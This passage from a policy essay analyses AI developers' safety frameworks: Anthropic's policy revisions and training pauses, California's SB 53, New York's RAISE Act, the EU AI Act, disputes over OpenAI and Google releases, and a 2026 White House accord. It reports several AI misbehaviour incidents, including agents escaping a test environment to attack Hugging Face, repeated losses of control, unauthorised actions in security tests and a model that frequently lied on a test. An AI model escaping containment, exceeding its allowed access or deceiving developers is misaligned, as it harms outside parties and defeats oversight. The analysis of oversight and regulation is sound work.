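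Anthropic also gave a technical reason for easing the security requirement in May 2025. It argued that the main danger at that threshold came from many people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. The timing is less reassuring, because the change took effect eight days before Anthropic first had to meet the requirement, when it applied the stronger standard to Claude Opus 4.

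In Version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic replaced its lists of required safeguards for future models with a general duty to argue that a model is safe, because it had found the lists too rigid. That reason had nothing to do with competitors, but Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because of what competitors might do. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to pressure it expected, without evidence that pausing alone had made anyone less safe.

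Version 3.0 came two weeks after Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold. This timing is also suggestive, because the old promise was closer to constraining the company than it had been in 2023, but there is no evidence that the difficulty caused the rewrite.

These questions can't settle every case, because a company can nearly always find a technical reason for a change it wants. A series of changes is better evidence than a single one. Some of Anthropic's revisions made the policy stricter, such as giving the trust the power to demand outside reviews, so the company has not simply removed whatever was inconvenient.

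### Rivals close behind

A handful of American companies build the most capable models, and Amodei estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models. It may seem pointless for these American companies to hold back a model if a Chinese company will publish a similar one within a year.

Withholding a dangerous ability protects the public only until an open model has the same ability, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they can download. The extra months can still be valuable. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and software makers can use a head start to repair such flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

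A developer may also pause because it fears losing control of its own model. That danger comes from the most capable systems, and an open model that is a year behind does little to change it. Leaders also speed up the field, as Amodei accepts, so other developers might slow down if a leader did.

A six-week pause would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China, so the leading American companies could pause once for that long without falling behind it. The same pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company, so for short pauses the rivals that matter most are the other American leaders. They are few enough to coordinate, and in September 2026 Amodei called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together.

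Some critics doubt that a slowdown will ever happen. In the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, would never agree to it. Within three months, two of the leading companies had paused some of their training, though separately and only for a few weeks.

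### Safeguards and delays since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic followed its framework by activating stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, and its policy required those safeguards at that threshold. The current policy commits Anthropic to maintain or improve them. The framework seems to have made a difference. Anthropic would have had good reason to guard against such weapons anyway, but it had chosen the threshold and the type of safeguard in advance, and it applied the safeguards without being sure that the model had reached the threshold.

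In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, withholding it from the public because it was too good at finding software flaws. The framework does not explain this decision, since none of its four thresholds is about hacking and the changelog does not record that version 3 ever had such a threshold. Anthropic had other reasons to be careful, because an attack using its model could have brought lawsuits, reputational damage and a government reaction. Scientific American reports that some researchers are wary of announcements that also advertise how powerful a company's models are.

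The US government soon showed that it could act without a new law. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department used export controls to order its suspension. A company that expects orders like this has a reason to hold back a dangerous model even if its safety framework would allow the release.

Over the summer, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions in security tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development. Steven Adler, a former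 OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also postponed some releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited its staff's use of a new model while it improved monitoring. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

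Anthropic paused alone twice in one year, after arguing that it could not promise to do so. The pauses are consistent with its policy, which leaves it free to stop when it chooses, but they weaken the claim that stopping is never a viable option for a safety-minded company.

The November delay may have helped Anthropic. Its shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. Rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may explain some of the rise, but investors clearly did not punish the delay. The announcement also responded to growing criticism from AI safety advocates, more than 100 of whom had protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

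Legislation had become more likely too. CyberScoop describes a broad voter backlash against AI in that month's midterm elections, and the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives had called AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority. Amodei made his own proposals for a law in the same essay. A company that hopes to influence legislation benefits from showing that it already follows some of the rules it recommends.

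Anthropic follows some of those rules only in part. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The gap gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise if its rivals don't do the same.

Monitoring has improved more. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they can see more than reviewers who rely on published documents. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer assesses only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the risks were acceptable.

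Some of the roadmap's goals have also held up. Anthropic wanted to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Meeting this goal improved Anthropic's own product and did not require it to hold back a model.

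Anthropic has not yet turned its recent delays into a new commitment. Version 3.4 of its policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It must decide whether to extend the training delay around the same time.

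## Laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after a California law began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The change was legal because California lets developers revise their frameworks, and Anthropic had already published a separate document to satisfy the law.

California, New York and the EU all require AI companies, in different ways, to write down their own safety tests and then carry them out. A legislature can require this without knowing which tests are best. Each company must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, for instance, but it chooses the threshold. This is close to Héritier and Lehmkuhl's "regulated self-regulation".

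Because the company writes its own framework, the wording determines how much the state can enforce. A developer that skips a test for hacking ability breaks the law if it promised to test every new model, but probably doesn't if it promised to test "where appropriate."

### What each law requires

California's law grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, that failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and then convened experts to suggest an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed the result, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025.

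New York followed with the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought it close to California's law. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban California does not have. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since become the third state with such a law.

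The EU's AI Act binds every company that sells a general-purpose AI model in Europe. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Two similar tiers | Providers of general-purpose models; the safety duties normally start at 10^25 operations |
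| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents and filings to a new state office | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents; signatories of the Code's safety chapter also write a framework |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines from 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models already on sale |
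| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

(For New York, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while the governor's announcement in December 2025 mentioned up to $3 million for repeat violations.)

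SB 53 requires a framework to cover topics including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased model weights, and risks from models the company uses only internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Under SB 53, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. The developer can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore does little to stop developers from weakening their frameworks by rewriting them, though it does prevent them from doing so quietly.

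The EU leaves developers less freedom. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter have to consider four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office their frameworks, along with a report on each covered model before release. They normally have to bring in outside evaluators. But most of this material goes to officials, and the public may see only a summary.

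### Who signed the EU code

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow Europe's use of AI, and was particularly concerned about copyright, delays to approvals and exposure of trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter an overreach. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list of signatories.

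Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul. When it signed the EU code, it agreed to write one for any model powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

Refusing to sign the code frees Meta from the code's particular procedures, but Meta still has to obey the AI Act in Europe. It must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For its most powerful models, it must also test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It can't cite the code as evidence that it complies, so it has to show the Commission some other adequate method. The Commission has said that non-signatories should expect more requests for information and suggested that they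 compare their own measures with the code's.

The fines also apply to both groups. The Commission could not impose any until August 2026, so developers who broke the rules in the first year risked only a later fine. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's other rules, mainly those for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but it did not propose changing the deadlines for general-purpose models.

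### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress could override the American laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, 36 state attorneys general opposed a second attempt in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

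President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge in court state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and on 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation that would. Hochul signed New York's amendments a week later.

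SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, but the threat to it matters because developers have less reason to build their procedures around a law that may not last. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the White House's March proposals also contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress had adopted the proposals unchanged, American developers' frameworks would have become voluntary again, except where EU law applied.

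### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI tested the model on professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three, which no earlier model had done, though its lead over its predecessor was sometimes small (90 per cent against 87 on the web applications). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it applied the label as a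 precaution.

OpenAI promises in the framework not to release a High model without safeguards. Some of these protect against misuse. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had put in place safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. The framework also calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

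The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without this second kind of safeguard. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and, the group argued, SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report.

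OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But it makes a legal duty depend on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test. The company relied instead on substitute measures and the judgement of its own experts. In 2025, OpenAI had also listed long-range autonomy as a "research category", meaning one it was still working out how to evaluate. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

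Several outsiders thought the text was clear, including Mowshowitz, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53. All of them want stricter rules for AI companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a court ruling would be. Still, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, requiring only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

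The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the model seems to have followed, so courts have not settled how to read an unclear framework. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 does not require them to do the same with frameworks, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule.

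### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to stop some of its training for two weeks. Three lawsuits followed in California, all relying mainly on laws much older than SB 53.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its laws on computer access and fraud. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, because only the attorney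 general can sue for them.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. He had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, and his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that other laws forbid, so SB 53 could still support the state's claim under that law.

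Some of the alleged conduct closely resembles a breach of SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about how carefully it contained and monitored its test models. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards the company had produced since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

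The state may have preferred the older laws because SB 53 has a high threshold. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is physically injured, though a separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it apparently injured nobody. The older laws also let the state ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

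Fines under the Unfair Competition Law can be larger than they look. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counts once. But courts have some freedom in how they count, and a misleading statement that reached many customers can amount to many violations. A company's public safety promises can therefore create legal risk even where no AI law mentions them.

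### Whether developers keep binding frameworks

Supporters of these laws expect companies to follow their frameworks more closely once breaking them is illegal. In terms of the keep-or-break rule, a company that breaks its framework would face an immediate fine as well as the remote chance of future legislation. That should help, but only if regulators notice the breach and the fine is large enough to change the company's decision.

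SB 53's $1 million fine is very small for the companies it covers. Gallagher, whose article sets out the Midas Project's case, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was nearing $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be about $600 million on that revenue, which is a much more serious threat, but the EU has had the power to impose it for only four months.

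There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has changed how developers treat their frameworks. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

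Google faced a similar complaint six weeks after the law took effect. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for the model it was said to run on. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the old evaluations still applied, then added that Google had run further tests and concluded that the release was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with separate safety documents, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

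In each of these cases, and in OpenAI's, the company denied breaking its framework and argued about what the text covered. The law does not seem to have stopped companies from doing this. But three disputes are weak evidence, and all come from a group that looks for violations, so they can't show how often companies keep their promises without dispute. Some of SB 53's effects are also hidden. Large developers regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from their internal models, and a company might fix a problem to avoid having to report it.

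SB 53 also doesn't explain OpenAI's cautious label for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had been treating its models as High in biology since 2025, before the law took effect.

### Whether binding frameworks become vaguer

Critics expect companies to promise less if their frameworks gain legal force. Invented numbers can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a clear framework brings a company goodwill worth 5 and a vague one brings 3. There is a one-in-four chance that the clear framework will one day forbid a release worth 10 to the company. Breaking the framework would do damage worth 4 to the company's reputation.

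Without a law, the company would break the clear framework if the conflict arose, at an expected cost of 1. The clear framework would still be worth 4 to the company, compared with 3 for the vague one, so it writes the clear one. With a fine of 12, breaking the framework would cost 16, so the company would keep it and give up the 10. The expected cost would then be 2.5, leaving the clear framework worth 2.5, so the company writes the vague one instead. A strong penalty makes a clear promise reliable, but it can also stop the company from making that promise.

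With a fine of only 1, the company still writes the clear framework and still breaks it when the conflict comes. If SB 53's fines were all that mattered, they would probably be too small to make developers more honest or more vague.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that making a commitment legally enforceable exposes a company to more than a fine. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An investigation, a lawsuit or a public finding that it had broken the law could each hurt Anthropic far more than the $1 million fine.

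OpenAI also now has two documents, the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, recorded a minor edit to the Frontier Governance Framework in July 2026. TokenFeed (2026), a satirical site and a weak source, describes that framework as a response to the rules in California and the EU, and the Preparedness Framework as going beyond legal requirements. If that is right, a repeat of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might depend on a different document from the one OpenAI uses to run its tests.

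| Company | Before SB 53 took effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One main policy, with specific safeguards and a promise to pause | A thinner legal framework, and a voluntary policy that no longer promises to pause alone |
| OpenAI | A framework linking High cybersecurity ability to safeguards against misbehaviour | The same framework, read as requiring long-range autonomy too, and a separate governance framework |

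This pattern fits the critics' prediction, but there are less suspicious explanations for having two documents. A legal framework has to follow a statute's order and definitions, while engineers need a more detailed document that they can revise quickly. Anthropic said its voluntary policy would describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. If separate documents let a company keep making ambitious voluntary promises, the public loses less than it would if the company had weakened its only framework.

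Anthropic's removal of its pause promise is also poor evidence that the law caused vagueness. The promise was in the voluntary document, so SB 53 gave the company little reason to remove it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for the removal. He said the promise created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could require a commercially disastrous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure.

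His point applies to binding laws too. If a company has a clear legal duty once its model reaches a certain threshold, it has a strong reason to conclude that the model is just below it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about such a judgement, and the ability in question had no agreed test. If a regulator insists on precise wording in the framework, the vagueness may therefore move to the evaluation.

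### A first step or a low ceiling

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the best case for California's approach, SB 53, in *Trust but Verify*. Governments face what the paper calls an evidence dilemma: writing detailed rules now may lock in bad ones, but waiting leaves the public unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check, and the state can use that evidence to write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want California to go on to settle how detailed frameworks should be and build its capacity to verify what companies report.

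Dean Ball, a policy analyst, goes further, arguing that the law's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Ball now works at OpenAI, and one of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic. Working for AI developers does not make their arguments wrong, but the industry clearly finds this kind of law easier to accept than the alternatives.

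SB 53 also applies to large developers that never made a voluntary commitment, such as a summit pledge, which reduces free-riding. These developers can't let their frameworks lapse when political attention shifts.

Critics reply that companies got the law they wanted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions. For example, an earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030. Gallagher identifies three remaining gaps: the law sets few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, no independent party checks whether companies follow their frameworks, and nothing stops companies from weakening them.

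Audits would close only the second gap. Gallagher thinks an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass it, because the framework was designed to be easy to satisfy. Similarly, the chemical industry's certifiers approved a plant's management system without judging its emissions.

Gallagher prefers the model of financial accounting. In the United States, an expert non-profit body overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors use. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something comparable for AI, in which the government sets the results it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the technical methods. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so not everyone in the industry favours self-written standards. This model would address Ball's worry that legislators can't keep up,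 but no such body exists yet, and its experts would have to come largely from the companies they were regulating.

New York could do part of this without a new institution. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If the office uses that power to specify what an adequate framework contains, developers will have less room to write one that is easy to meet. The office can start enforcing the act on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides the act before then.

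## The White House accord of September 2026

While New York was preparing to enforce its law, the federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's new term for AI. The companies said they would monitor their models, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to take the first steps by the end of the year.

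### Security failures and a deadlocked Congress

Over the summer, AI models had repeatedly accessed computer systems they were supposed to leave alone. Anthropic reported four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests that had gone wrong similarly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to these incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

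Some developers were asking for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called in September for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk wanted the leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

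The public was worried too, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said slowing development would be good.

Congress had not agreed on a response. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said advances in the technology had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. A voluntary accord let the White House respond before the election without waiting for Congress or dropping its opposition to new rules.

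### What the companies promised

The accord describes "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company should:

1. monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways"
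2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and see that problems are fixed

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. They said it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

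The accord does not require a company to delay or withhold a model. If an auditor finds that a control has failed, the company should fix it but does not have to stop using the model in the meantime. This promise is therefore much easier to keep than a pause commitment, and it needs no competitor clause. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them. Anthropic, for example, had said in September that it wanted outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's.

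Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, objects to the accord's wording in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies involved in foreign investment, and the law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. He also finds the accord less detailed than the White House pledges of 2023.

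Martin is right that the accord is unenforceable, but his reading of the wording is a little harsh. The accord closes by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is a promise in ordinary English. A company that never hired an auditor would plainly have broken that promise. The harder problem is a company that hires an auditor but gives them very little to do.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

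The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. xAI had become part of SpaceX, and the list published in December names SpaceX instead.

Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), it came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who were sitting next to each other at the dinner. Huang then helped gather support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text before the companies met Trump for lunch. In Glachant's terms, the accord falls between a unilateral commitment and a negotiated agreement. The government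 took part in the drafting, but there is no sign that officials pushed the companies to accept more than they were offering.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles later in the autumn, so Microsoft had no general objection to voluntary pledges. If the accord makes federal legislation less likely, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit without having promised to hire an auditor. That would be free-riding, although either company may have its own audits anyway.

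The missing signatures weaken the supporters' best argument, that a modest text can bring in the whole industry. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Pichai described the moment as "historic and consequential" and that the companies disagreed about how serious the risks were. The argument still has some force because Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI, which had signed only one chapter, both accepted outside audits in this accord. A Future of Life Institute reviewer had also found that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases, so a board committee that could insist on repairs would be a real change.

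Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". But Amodei, one of the signatories, stressed that the accord was only a start and told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

### Suspending a model and threatening a law

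Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. On the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused the technology. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts against companies that mislead the public. It would be the obvious agency to pursue a company that advertised an audit it never had.

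The threat of legislation was weak when the companies signed. The accord mentions future laws but doesn't say that one will follow if the companies fail to keep their commitments. At least one specific bill existed, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. But OpenAI supported the bill, so the prospect of it passing put little pressure on that company.

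The threat of legislation has grown since the Democrats won the House in the midterms. Any bill would still need to pass the Senate and then get either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

The government has a faster way to act than waiting for Congress. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. The order was not a punishment for breaching the accord, because the accord did not exist yet.

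A company might fear an order like this more than a law that is years away. But the order supports a promise only if the government is more likely to use it against a company that breaks the promise. For example, suppose a suspension would cost a company 100 and a thorough audit would cost 10.

| | Chance of suspension without the audit | Chance with the audit | What the audit saves | What the company does |
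|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government decides case by case | 30% | 28% | 2 | skips the audit |
| The government says it will suspend models from companies without an audit | 60% | 28% | 32 | pays for the audit |

In the first row, the company faces a serious threat but still has no reason to keep its promise, because what it does about audits hardly changes the threat. That change is the d in the keep-or-break rule, applied to an order instead of a law. The real difference may be larger than 2 points, since a good audit could catch a dangerous flaw before officials hear about it. But an audit could also increase the risk. If a bad report might reach the government and lead to a suspension, a company has a reason to ask its auditor narrow questions.

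A threatened law would also normally apply to every developer, including those that never signed, whereas a suspension hits one company and helps its competitors. A suspension may also depend on politics. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that either fact affected a decision about a model. Still, when officials decide case by case and have not said what they will punish, a company can't know whether keeping its promises will protect it. It may put more effort into staying on good terms with the administration.

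One clear advantage of the power to act case by case is that officials can respond to a danger nobody thought to mention in a pledge. This power would support the accord better if the White House said in advance which failures would lead to an order. Export controls would be an awkward tool for such orders, however, since failing to hold a board meeting has little to do with foreign access to technology.

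Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the risks. He points out that the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. This is the accord's main gap, because none of its four layers makes a company pay for harm to outsiders.

"Only" is probably too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 without a law requiring it. Audits and liability can also work together, since an audit report showing that a company knew about a flaw and didn't fix it would be useful evidence in a lawsuit like those over the Hugging Face attack. But the prospect of a lawsuit, like that of a suspension, may tempt a company to keep its audit narrow.

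### The December deadlines

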